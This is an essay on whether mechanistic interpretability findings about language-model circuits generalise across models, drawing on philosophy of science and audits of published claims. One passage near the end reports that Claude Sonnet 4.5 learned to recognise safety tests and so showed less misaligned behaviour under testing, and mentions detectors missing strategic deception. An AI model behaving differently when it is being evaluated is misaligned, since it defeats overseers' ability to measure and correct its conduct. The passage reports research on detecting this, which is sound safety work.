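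The claim holds less well when the background changes. If an added sentence repeats Mary's name too, the signal should no longer favour either name. But Nainani and colleagues found that the model still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time, so something the claim leaves out must be helping the model choose.

Breadth depends on how much detail the claim includes. The finding has almost no breadth as a claim about heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, because those numbers are useless in another network. It has fairly good breadth as a claim about a type of head, because the role may be much more common. Heads that attend to the subject mattered in all three models that Xu compared.

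It isn't always clear whether a claim has failed on stability or on breadth. When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences with random names at the end, its S-inhibition heads no longer worked as the claim describes. This is a failure of stability if the fine-tuned network is regarded as the same model in new conditions, and a failure of breadth if it is regarded as a new model. Which label is used matters less than stating that the claim doesn't hold after this kind of training.

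### A mechanism of what?

The new mechanists, philosophers who study how scientists explain things by their parts, define a mechanism by what it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a widely accepted definition is that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised in a way that makes them responsible for the phenomenon. Every mechanism is therefore a mechanism for some phenomenon, a principle sometimes called Glennan's Law after the philosopher Stuart Glennan. A part belongs to the mechanism only if it is relevant to that phenomenon.

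Researchers partly determine how far an explanation extends when they choose what to explain. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads if the phenomenon is giving the right name, and three if it is changing the answer after a swap. The two circuits aren't competing accounts of one mechanism, and a second network could match GPT-2 small on one phenomenon but not the other.

A badly chosen phenomenon can also combine things that don't belong together. Rai and colleagues treated two tasks as one, and this broad description of the phenomenon made the resulting circuit look more general than either of the mechanisms it probably contained.

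After choosing the phenomenon, we still have to decide how to divide the system into parts. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, imagines someone dividing a neuron into quarters to explain how it passes on a signal. The first quarter changes the second, the second changes the third, and so on. This describes real parts and causes but explains very little. Franklin-Hall argues that the new mechanists have no adequate rule for excluding such accounts. The equivalent for a 12-layer transformer is that layers 1 to 3 pass information to layers 4 to 6, and so on to the output. This is true of every such transformer on every task, so breadth alone doesn't show that an explanation is good.

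Franklin-Hall also notes that mechanists can explain a regularity across many systems only with a model that applies to all of them, and that such a model has to be somewhat abstract. Researchers who want to explain why many language models can continue repeated text therefore have to leave out details of each one, even ones they know.

### Generality in the philosophy of interpretability

Philosophers who write about interpretability disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the idea of a single true way to divide a network into parts. They think interpretability researchers should follow biologists, who study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one. They would judge a division by how well it helps researchers understand,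 predict and intervene for a given purpose.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises contains its own explanation, which researchers can uncover. They call it the "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique. But they accept that the best explanation for a person depends on their concepts and aims. Someone who needs a guarantee of safety, for example, needs a more precise account than someone who only wants to steer the model.

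The disagreement affects whether comparing two networks can give a single answer. In principle it can if each network has one true explanation, but if each has several good ones, the networks may match under one description and differ under another. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for one XOR network, which seems to support Williams and colleagues, at least for small networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that some of those explanations would fail a stricter test of what happens at each layer.

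Williams and colleagues also distinguish the content of a representation from its vehicle. The content is what the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and the vehicle is the neuron or direction that carries it. Two models can represent the same content with different vehicles. Because researchers use the word "feature" for both content and vehicle, a claim about several models can sound broader than it is.

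Neither view requires an explanation to be general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to a model $M$ over a set of inputs $D$ if the intermediate values it predicts closely match $M$'s activations at each layer. An explanation could meet this standard perfectly and still be false of every other model, or of $M$ on inputs outside $D$.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss generality when they ask what makes one faithful explanation better than another. They rate circuit research well on accuracy but poorly on unification, because most studies examine one circuit at a time and there are few general principles about which circuits a network will contain. They worry that listing the features of one model after another could resemble naming beetles without learning how the species evolved. They want principles that hold for a reason, unlike the statement that every member of a certain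 school board is bald, which could be true by coincidence. Similarly, a circuit could appear in every model examined so far only because of which models people happened to build.

Hitchcock and Woodward's account suggests that a useful principle would specify which conditions determine the circuit. It would then cover many networks and show what each one's mechanism depends on. The link between attention rate and algorithm in the modular addition networks is an early example, though it also needs the network's width as a second variable.

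## Inferring from a studied model to an unstudied one

Suppose researchers know that three S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small can switch which name the model prefers, and want to know whether such heads do the same in a model that nobody has examined. The simplest approach is to assume they do unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this "simple induction" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on how biologists and social scientists extrapolate. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, that this inference oddly seems best justified where people know least, because they can't name many differences between two systems they know little about.

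Cartwright (2011), a philosopher of science, argues that simple induction needs a large and varied set of cases, plus a reason to believe that what they have in common will carry over to new ones. The number of cases needed depends on the property. One good experiment on an electron is enough to establish the charge of all electrons, but the colour of one bird is only sometimes a guide to the colour of the next.

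Some properties of a neural network hold for every model with the same architecture, while others vary between training runs. A standard one-layer transformer can't contain an induction head because of how attention works, so researchers don't need to check this in a sample of trained models. A head's number within its layer matches across models only by chance. Most claims about circuits fall between these two cases, so researchers need a further reason to expect a claim to hold in an unstudied model.

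### The extrapolator's circle

The best reason to extend an explanation from a studied model to an unstudied one would be that both use the same mechanism. But to be sure of that, researchers would have to know the second model's mechanism, and then they wouldn't need the first model. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi gives a minimal example in *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019). If $X$ affects $Y$ through $Z$ in one population, researchers could justify extending that claim to a second population by showing that $X$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects $Y$ there. But those two findings would already show how $X$ affects $Y$ in the second population, without any evidence from the first.

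Steel's answer is comparative process tracing, which means comparing two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that matters. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers had found no such effect in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many of those people also had hepatitis B, another cause of the disease, and a controlled experiment on humans would have been unethical. Researchers therefore needed to find out whether humans respond more like rats or mice.

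The body processes aflatoxins in two phases. The first is similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans don't. Human cells in the laboratory also responded more like rat cells than mouse cells. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats are the better model for humans without tracing the whole process in a living person.

If every effect of a poison has to pass through one late stage, comparing that stage alone can be enough, because any earlier difference that matters will show up there.

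It is hard to find such a stage in a transformer, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream and any later layer can read it, so information can usually bypass a given head. Xu suggested that Pythia 1B solves the indirect-object task by an early route as well as a late one. If so, comparing only the late heads would miss the early route. Everything passes through the final vector at the last token, but the model turns that vector directly into a prediction, so comparing two models there is little better than comparing their outputs.

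Steel's more general advice, to look for differences where they would matter to the claim, is easier to follow. Olsson and colleagues described two kinds of induction circuit, one relying on a previous-token head and the other on position information. This difference doesn't matter to the claim that induction heads continue repeated text. But before extending the claim that ablating previous-token heads stops induction heads from doing this, a researcher has to check which kind of circuit the new model has.

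Khosrowi points out that Steel's method extends only claims about whether a cause matters, not about how much it matters. The method also worked for aflatoxins partly because people had already been exposed to them. Predicting the effect of something that nobody has tried is harder. For example, free bed nets reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but in some places people use them for fishing. Where nobody has a net yet, statistics on nets can't show how people will use them.

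A network is easier to study in this respect, because anyone with its weights can try the ablation. The circle is then less of an obstacle, but what the first model contributes is also less clear.

### The other factors a cause needs

Even if a component has the same role in two models, ablating it can have different effects, because causes rarely work alone. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, calls the other things a cause needs its support factors. She represents the effect of a policy $X$ on an outcome $Y$ as

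$$Y = a + bX + W,$$

where $a$ is a baseline that can differ from person to person, $W$ is the contribution of other causes, and $b$ is how much difference the policy makes. The value of $b$ depends on the support factors, so it also varies from person to person. A controlled trial measures its average among the people who took part. Except by coincidence, that average will be the same elsewhere only if the support factors occur in the same combinations and proportions.

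Name-mover heads also have support factors, since they rely on the S-inhibition signal to attend to the right name. The effect of an ablation may depend on what the model lacks. For example, ablating the name movers should do more damage in a model that has no backup heads to take over.

Cartwright's main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers how to feed their children better and supplied extra food. World Bank evaluators credited it and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall in malnutrition there. Bangladesh copied the programme, but after six years malnutrition was as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it.

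Families in Bangladesh often gave the child the project's food in place of its usual share, which went to someone else. Men did the shopping, and in some households the mother-in-law controlled the food. It may be true in both places that children are better fed when the person who controls their food knows more about nutrition, cares most about the child and has extra food to give. But in Bangladesh the mother often didn't control the food, and the project's food often wasn't extra.

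Researchers can make the same mistake about an attention head. Rivière and Trott found several apparent word-sense heads in Pythia-14M. One of them attended to the previous token, which was the adjective only when the adjective came right before the noun.

In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), Cartwright says that relying on a result in a new place requires evidence that the cause can play the same role there and that at least some individuals there have the complete set of support factors. A trial in the original place can't establish either, however well it is run.

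### Carrying a result to new inputs

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out mathematically when researchers can carry an experimental result from one population to another, which they call transportability. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and doctors want to know the average effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can combine the results from Los Angeles with the ages of New Yorkers:

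$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $do(x)$ means setting the treatment to $x$ instead of observing who takes it, $y$ is the outcome, and $z$ is the age group. The star marks quantities for New York.

The same formula works for a circuit, with an ablation as the treatment and the sentence template in place of age. Suppose ablating a head lowers a model's accuracy by 0.8 on template A and by 0.2 on template B. If 90% of the prompts use template A, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If only 30% do, it is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The first average is a poor estimate of how much the head matters on the second set of prompts, even though the model is the same.

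Within one model, the formula's main assumption is fairly safe. The weights don't change, so ablating the head in the same way has the same effect on a given prompt, whichever dataset the prompt comes from. But the formula uses the average effect for each template, and that average can change if the template's prompts change.

Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can go wrong with an example that replaces age with language skills. If the treatment's effect really depends on age, and New Yorkers reach a given skill level at a different age, then the effect at that level will differ between the cities. A template can be misleading in the same way. Suppose the ablation causes a loss of 0.9 on prompts with common names and 0.1 on prompts with rare names, and seven-eighths of the original template A prompts had common names. The average loss is then 0.8, as before. If only half of the new template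 A prompts have common names, the loss on template A falls to 0.5, and the loss for the 90/10 mix is 0.47 instead of 0.74.

The formula also can't predict results for a template that the original study didn't include. Reweighting results from sentences that repeat one name can't show what happens when a sentence repeats both names, as in Nainani and colleagues' prompts.

### Why the formula fails for a new model

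To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes and add an extra arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. For new inputs to the same model, the only extra arrow points to the template, because only the mix of prompts has changed. For a new model, an extra arrow must also point to accuracy, because the weights are different and the ablation may have a different effect on every template. If every variable has an extra arrow, the two populations may have nothing in common, and researchers have to work out the effect in the new one from scratch.

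Suppose the new model has a backup head that takes over on template A, so that an ablation causes a loss of only 0.1 on template A but still causes a loss of 0.2 on template B. For the 30/70 mix, the formula predicts a loss of 0.38, but the true loss is 0.17. No reweighting could have given 0.17, since every weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2 is at least 0.2.

According to Khosrowi, populations can differ in the distributions of their variables, the sizes of their causal effects, or the causal connections themselves. Reweighting deals only with differences in distribution. For example, extra tutoring might increase the benefit of schooling in one place by helping students to revise, but reduce it in another where classmates look down on those who need help. Knowing how many students in the second place receive tutoring doesn't reveal that its effect is reversed. That requires evidence about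 how schooling works there, which leads back to the extrapolator's circle.

Equal performance isn't strong evidence of a shared mechanism either. Cartwright describes three toasters on sale in Oxford that do the same job but presumably differ inside, because the most expensive cost almost four times as much as the cheapest. The networks trained on $S_5$ shared a design and training data, so they had more in common than the toasters, but they still learned different representations.

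*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends transportability for assessing when interpretability findings carry over. Transportability makes the necessary assumptions explicit, but it can't show that two models satisfy them. Some of the evidence that they do has to come from examining more than one model.

### Training runs as a sample

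If researchers find a mechanism in every training run they examine, they can estimate how common it is among runs of the same design. Suppose a share $q$ of all seeds lack the mechanism. The chance that $n$ independent seeds all have it is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share that the results can't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

With nine seeds this is about 28%, because if 28% of seeds lacked the mechanism, all nine would still have it about one time in twenty. The table applies the formula to some results from earlier studies.

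| Finding | Runs | Share of new runs that could be exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford models need two heads to redirect the answer, at a threshold of 90% | 5 of 5 | 45% |
| The strongest previous-token heads in Pythia-14M are in layer 3 or 4 | 9 of 9 | 28% |
| MLPs trained on $S_5$ don't learn the six-dimensional representation | 50 of 50 | 6% |

These are upper limits, not best guesses, and other evidence may make a much smaller share more plausible. Still, a handful of seeds can rule out little. Reducing the limit to 5% would take 59 runs without an exception, which is easy with toy networks but very expensive with large language models.

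The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test for the mechanism never gives a false result. It also applies only to runs that vary in the same ways as the sample. If all nine runs used the training text in the same order, for example, they can't show what happens when the order changes.

Combining model sizes can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Treating the 36 runs in which Trott found previous-token attention as draws from one population would lower the limit to about 8%. But that limit applies to an equal mix of the four sizes he studied, which doesn't include models with 7 billion parameters.

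### Why model families are not a random sample

A claim about language models in general needs a sample of designs and training sets as well as seeds. Trott's 36 runs all belong to the Pythia family, so for this purpose they are a sample of one. Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern of truth directions in six models, but from only three families. Even if those families had been drawn at random, by the formula up to 63% of families could still lack the pattern.

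The models that researchers study are not a random sample, since developers build most models for the research or commercial reasons that Trott describes. Developers also copy one another's designs and train on overlapping web text, so a circuit that appears in five model families could be due to something those families share. Researchers narrow the selection further by choosing models that they can download, that fit on their computers and that perform the task well.

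Trott compares the problem to one in cognitive science, where researchers long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Psychologists could respond by studying people elsewhere. Language model researchers have no such existing population to sample from, and the models people most want to know about often have not been built yet.

Training models to differ in chosen ways may therefore be more useful than studying more of the models already available. If researchers trained models that differed only in their data, or only in how they represent position, they could find out which choices affect a mechanism and test the mechanism's stability more directly than by surveying released models. Trott calls for more open models trained under controlled conditions, though he expects this to need large-scale coordination between institutions. He sees the eventual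 aim as something like a family tree that researchers could use to predict which pairs of models will share which mechanisms.

### Studying every model afresh

If software can analyse each new model directly, arguing that GPT-2 small resembles another model may seem unnecessary, because researchers could run the same program on both. This objection is serious because biologists studying aflatoxins and economists planning nutrition programmes have no comparable option.

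Trott replies that someone would still have to describe and compare the resulting circuits, and that a theory of generalisability would itself be a sign of progress because it would explain what makes two models alike or different. That is a good reason for scientists to want such a theory, but it matters less to an auditor who only needs to know whether one particular model is safe. If direct evidence about that model were reliable and easy to get, the auditor would be right to prefer it.

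Analyzing the unstudied model directly is often neither easy nor reliable at present. The searches by He and colleagues showed that ruling out every pair of heads in a large model takes a huge number of interventions, even for a single task. Joshi and colleagues note that such experiments can also require people to label the outputs. Methods that take less work can be misleading. Automatic descriptions of features can score well even when the features come from random structure, and circuit searches can give different results when only the prompts or settings change. Outsiders often can't run the analysis because many companies don't release their models' weights.

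Explanations of earlier models can shorten the search even if they are sometimes wrong. In each of the five Stanford models, the pair that redirected the answer had one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. Only 288 of the 10,296 pairs in a sixth model of this design would fit that pattern. If a researcher tested those first and 45% of new seeds were exceptions, the search would take about 4,800 tests on average, less than half as many as testing every pair.

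This use of an old explanation avoids the extrapolator's circle, because the researcher doesn't have to assume that the new model is similar. They use the explanation to decide where to look, then run an experiment on the new model to check whether it was right. This saves work only if they can recognise when it was wrong. A pair that fails the swap is easy to reject, but a model with a second, unfamiliar mechanism could pass a test designed for the first one.

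Automated analysis also needs a trained model. Zhong and colleagues found a link between a modular addition network's attention rate and the algorithm it learns, and someone choosing the rate for a new network can use that link before training begins.

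## What an interpretability claim should state

Readers can judge how widely an explanation applies only if its authors say what they tested and what they think the result covers. Two teams audited published papers in 2026. One compared the wording of claims with the evidence for them, and the other checked whether authors disclose their assumptions.

### Wording and evidence

Joshi and colleagues used a three-level scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to grade 186 claims from 50 papers. They graded each claim twice, once for what its method can establish and once for what its wording implies. They also recommend using transportability to judge when findings carry over.

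| Level | Question | Example: a model refusing harmful requests | Typical wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Do two things occur together? | A probe predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse | "predicts", "correlates with" |
| Intervention | Does changing one change the other? | Altering the activations changes how often the model refuses | "mediates", "causally affects" |
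| Counterfactual | Would this case have gone differently? | On a prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | "encodes", "the circuit" |

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) were worded at a higher level than their method supported. For 76, the difference was one level, typically because researchers changed some activations, saw an effect and wrote about "the circuit". For the other 23, it was two levels, as when a paper reports a probe's accuracy as "the model encodes X". Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%. Overly strong wording was as common in the rest of a paper as in its abstract, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

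These figures are uncertain because language models did most of the grading and people graded only about 25 claims. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, produced the main results with some human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then graded the same claims from fixed instructions. The share of claims graded as too strongly worded ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large, and was only 42% for Opus 4.5 the second time.

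The grading rules are also open to dispute. The audit counts "the model encodes X" as a counterfactual claim, two levels above what a probe supports. But the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors counts "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which a probe does support.

Interventions and counterfactuals are also harder to distinguish for networks than for people, because researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one component changed. But a rerun can't show that a circuit is the only one that would produce the behaviour, and the audit also places claims of uniqueness at the third level.

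Joshi and colleagues stress that strong wording doesn't make a finding wrong. One paper they graded described an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which its methods didn't support, but several other groups had replicated its results.

Their scale measures the strength of a claim but not its scope. "Ablating these heads lowers accuracy" is at the right level for an ablation study, but it doesn't specify the model, the prompts or the kind of ablation.

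### Undisclosed assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for a different omission. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold before a result supports a causal claim. When researchers replace a component's activation and the model's answer changes, Lin and Liu think that calling the component part of the model's circuit relies on three assumptions:

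- the circuit includes every route by which the model produces the behaviour,
- the replacement doesn't activate a route that the model normally leaves unused,
- the metric captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

A large effect doesn't show that these conditions hold, since it could have travelled by a normally unused route.

In Lin and Liu's first audit, one coder examined ten papers, including the indirect-object study by Wang and colleagues. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Eight treated a score such as faithfulness, at least in part, as if it settled the causal question. The other two were about how such scores can mislead. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so they don't claim that the proportions hold for the field.

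In the second audit, two coders read only the titles, abstracts and publication details of 30 papers. They again recorded no paper with a section dedicated to assumptions. This is weak evidence about the full papers, because an abstract would rarely reveal whether a later section lists assumptions, though Lin and Liu treat it as their most robust finding. The coders also often disagreed. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions in 57% of cases (kappa = 0.26). Either 19 or 26 papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

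Their criticism of Wang and colleagues seems partly unfair. They write that the indirect-object study never addressed parallel routes, a concern they credit to a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues had already tested their circuit for completeness and described backup name movers. The study therefore contains evidence against the assumption that ablations leave other routes unchanged, though readers have to recognise it as such.

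### Proposals for better claims

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the class of interventions they are considering, and the explanations that fit their evidence equally well. They illustrate the last requirement with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although only one is magnetised, a difference that can be found only by testing them with a magnet.

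A claim based on the swaps that He and colleagues performed on the indirect-object task should state the quantity measured and the intervention. The quantity is the share of prompts on which the model changes its preferred name. The intervention replaces the activations of chosen heads at the last token with those from a sentence in which Mary, instead of John, gives the drink. This changes which name is repeated, but it also moves the repeated name's first appearance from second place to first. A successful swap therefore can't show whether the heads carry the name or its position. Sentences that reverse the order of the names but still repeat "John" could help distinguish the two.

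According to Joshi and colleagues, how precisely a model's features must be identified depends on the use: a classifier can work with any linear remixing of the features, steering needs the right group of directions for a concept, and editing a piece of knowledge needs the individual directions. Their checklist for authors ends with a line on what the claim applies to "and not beyond". The sample answer is English subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, which excludes other languages, larger models and other tasks.

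Lin and Liu focus on assumptions. They propose that researchers state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, what kind of argument supports it. In the main text, researchers would number their assumptions and justify each one. For each core assumption, they would also provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of a finding that would count against it. They would then explain how their conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed. Lin and Liu borrow this approach from econometrics, where researchers still disagree about causes but can argue about specific, stated assumptions.

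McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, proposes a rule for scientists who use machine learning to look for mechanisms in their data. They would have to do at least one of three things: state the assumptions that make the mechanism identifiable, run a test that distinguishes it from competing mechanisms, or describe the mechanisms that remain possible. An interpretability team that can't run another experiment could still do the third.

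*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses the dispute over how networks learn $S_5$ to argue that the field needs a shared way to check results. It proposes a public platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time. Instead of fixing the rules now, it proposes turning the recurring lessons into review guidelines that remain open to revision. Its early examples include testing on held-out inputs, reporting failures as well as favourable cases, and running the same method on a random model.

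They also suggest software that tracks which assumptions each claim depends on and warns people who follow a claim when one of its assumptions fails. Such a warning would have been useful when Nainani and colleagues showed the limits of the published indirect-object algorithm. So far the software is only a proposal and has no community of users.

### Constraints on generality in psychology

Psychologists have a similar problem, because they test a few people and usually want to learn about many. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, proposed that every empirical paper state which populations its authors expect the findings to apply to, and why. A methods section might report that the participants were students at the University of Illinois. The statement would add whether the authors expect the same result from all students, all adults or only students at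 similar universities.

The statement also covers the materials, procedures and historical setting. Authors would include known limits and those that experts would consider plausible, but would leave out obvious ones, such as that participants in a hearing experiment must be able to hear.

One of their examples is a study of bridge players, who expected to do better in each session than they did, even though they accurately remembered their past scores. In their sample statement, they predict the same pattern among people who regularly compete against the same group in other games of skill, but add that it might hold only for games that also involve luck. Another researcher could test the prediction in a different card game and the limit in a game without luck.

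These statements also help people interpret a failed replication. *Constraints on Generality* argues that researchers who know the intended population can sample from it, and *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) adds that it is often impossible to tell afterwards whether a new study was close enough to the original. The same problem arises with Xu's finding that ablating S-inhibition heads barely changed OLMoE's accuracy on the indirect-object task. The finding helps show how far the mechanism extends if the original claim is about GPT-2 small, but it is a possible counterexample if the claim is about transformers in general.

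Model instances correspond roughly to participants in a psychology study, prompts to materials, and ablations and metrics to procedures. The comparison is weakest for the target population. A psychologist can write "all adults" and others will know whom to recruit, but language models have no such agreed population, as Trott pointed out. Interpretability researchers can, however, identify the exact model they tested and retest it as often as they like.

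### Seven scope conditions

The table below combines these proposals with problems that arose in the circuit studies. None of the papers presents the list in this form.

| Scope condition | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model instances | The exact networks tested, the wider group the claim is meant for, and the reason for expecting it to hold there | Readers confuse two networks that share the name "GPT-2 124M" |
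| Inputs | The prompts tested and the properties of them that the explanation relies on | Someone applies an account of sentences with one repeated name to sentences with two |
| Behaviour and metric | What the model does and how the score measures it | OLMoE looks poor by accuracy but almost perfect at ranking the two names |
| Intervention | What the researchers changed, where, and what they put in its place | A circuit that works with corrupted values outside it fails when those values are zero |
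| Level of description | Whether the claim is about particular heads, types of head or an algorithm | Someone looks for head 8.6 in a network where that number means nothing |
| Variation within the model | How much the result changes with new prompts and other reasonable settings | Two searches of one model differ as much as searches of two models |
| Expected failures | Where the explanation should break down, and what result would count against it | Nobody can tell a known limit from a refutation |

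The entries on behaviour and intervention follow Joshi and colleagues. The last entry adapts Lin and Liu's request for a finding that would count against each assumption.

Authors should separate what they tested from what they expect. "This holds only for GPT-2 small" is a safe claim in a study of GPT-2 small, but it doesn't help someone with another model. It is more useful to name a wider group of models, explain why the mechanism should occur in them, and admit that nobody has checked. "Not tested" is also a good entry, and far better than leaving readers to guess.

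### One claim before and after

As a sample of strong wording, the grading instructions used by Joshi and colleagues include the sentence "These heads perform the IOI task", where IOI stands for indirect object identification. Here is a version that applies the seven conditions, using only results that Wang and colleagues had in 2022:

> In GPT-2 small, as released by OpenAI, 26 attention heads account for 87% of the average gap in logits between the right name and the wrong one on sentences from 15 templates in which one of two names occurs twice. The test replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The explanation describes types of head and what they pass to one another. It does not explain the MLPs, and its head numbers apply only to this network. A first look at GPT-2 medium found a small set of heads acting directly on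 the output, but not all of them attended to the names, so the claim does not yet extend to that model. How much the circuit would change in a new search is unknown. The explanation may fail when both names occur twice, because the model's error rate then rises from 0.7% to 23%. If exchanging the S-inhibition heads' signals between sentences that repeat different names left the model's preference unchanged, that would count against the explanation.

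This is much longer, but most of it only gathers facts the authors already had. An abstract could keep the first two sentences, and the rest could go in a table.

Later results would also have supported the longer version. He and colleagues later carried out an exchange of this kind, and it usually changed the model's preference. Nainani and colleagues confirmed the problem with two repeated names, which a reader of only the short version would have had no reason to expect.

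### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by whether it helps with a measurable task. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing a proxy task that gives measurable feedback on progress towards a larger goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

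The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field far more effort, did no better.

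If a method this simple can repair a safety test, it is reasonable to conclude that this use doesn't require a detailed account of the mechanism. But the success involved only one model, one set of tests and one direction. Google DeepMind's team ultimately wants to suppress such awareness in future models that nobody can test yet, and it treats Sonnet 4.5 as one of the best available substitutes. Whether the result will extrapolate to those models is still unknown.

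*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", then miss more strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking what would happen on a different distribution of inputs. The team had itself predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this prediction mostly failed.

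Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. This seems too strict, because a method that works on many varied tests deserves some trust even if nobody knows why it works. Their argument is stronger when the real situation differs from all the tests in ways nobody can list.

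McCormick's example of miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air, shows that a wrong explanation can be useful for a long time. Foul surroundings did predict outbreaks, and better sanitation often improved health. But a town that got rid of the smell and left its water contaminated could not have predicted from the theory that people would still fall ill.

The pragmatic view justifies a shorter list for some claims. Someone who reports that a steering direction works may not need to say whether it corresponds to a type of head or a step in an algorithm. They still need to identify the model and inputs, define what counts as working, describe the intervention and say where they expect it to fail. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues give a similar reply to people who think practical results are enough. "The model steers well" isn't evidence until someone has defined steering well and checked that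 the benchmark resembles how people will use the model.

### Cost and box-ticking

Most of the seven conditions take only a few sentences to state, because researchers already know which model, prompts and ablation they used. Measuring variation within a model takes more work because it requires repeated searches, and testing other training runs can be very expensive if nobody has released them. Requiring every paper to do all of this would exclude a lot of useful exploratory work. Researchers could still publish that work if they only had to report what they did and didn't test. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues similarly want guidelines to contain only minimal requirements, and they don't want anyone to rely on an auditing system before it has been tried in practice.

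Authors have a reason to avoid stating the limits of their findings, since broad findings are easier to publish and attract more attention. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay propose that journals require all authors to state these limits, so that careful authors aren't at a disadvantage.

Authors could still fill a compulsory section with standard phrases. Lin and Liu accept this risk and ask reviewers to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, but their own coders often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Even the psychologists' proposal includes a stock closing sentence, in which authors say they know of no other characteristics that the results depend on.

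Software could help with checking because it is cheap. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, repeated grading by language models cost about $139 for 1,468 judgments. Given how much the models' judgments differed, a journal could reasonably use the models to flag sentences for a human reviewer but not to reject papers.

If authors must name a specific case, the entry on expected failures is probably the hardest to fill with empty phrases. Another team can test "The explanation may fail when both names occur twice" by trying such sentences, but "These results may not generalise to other models" can never turn out to be wrong.
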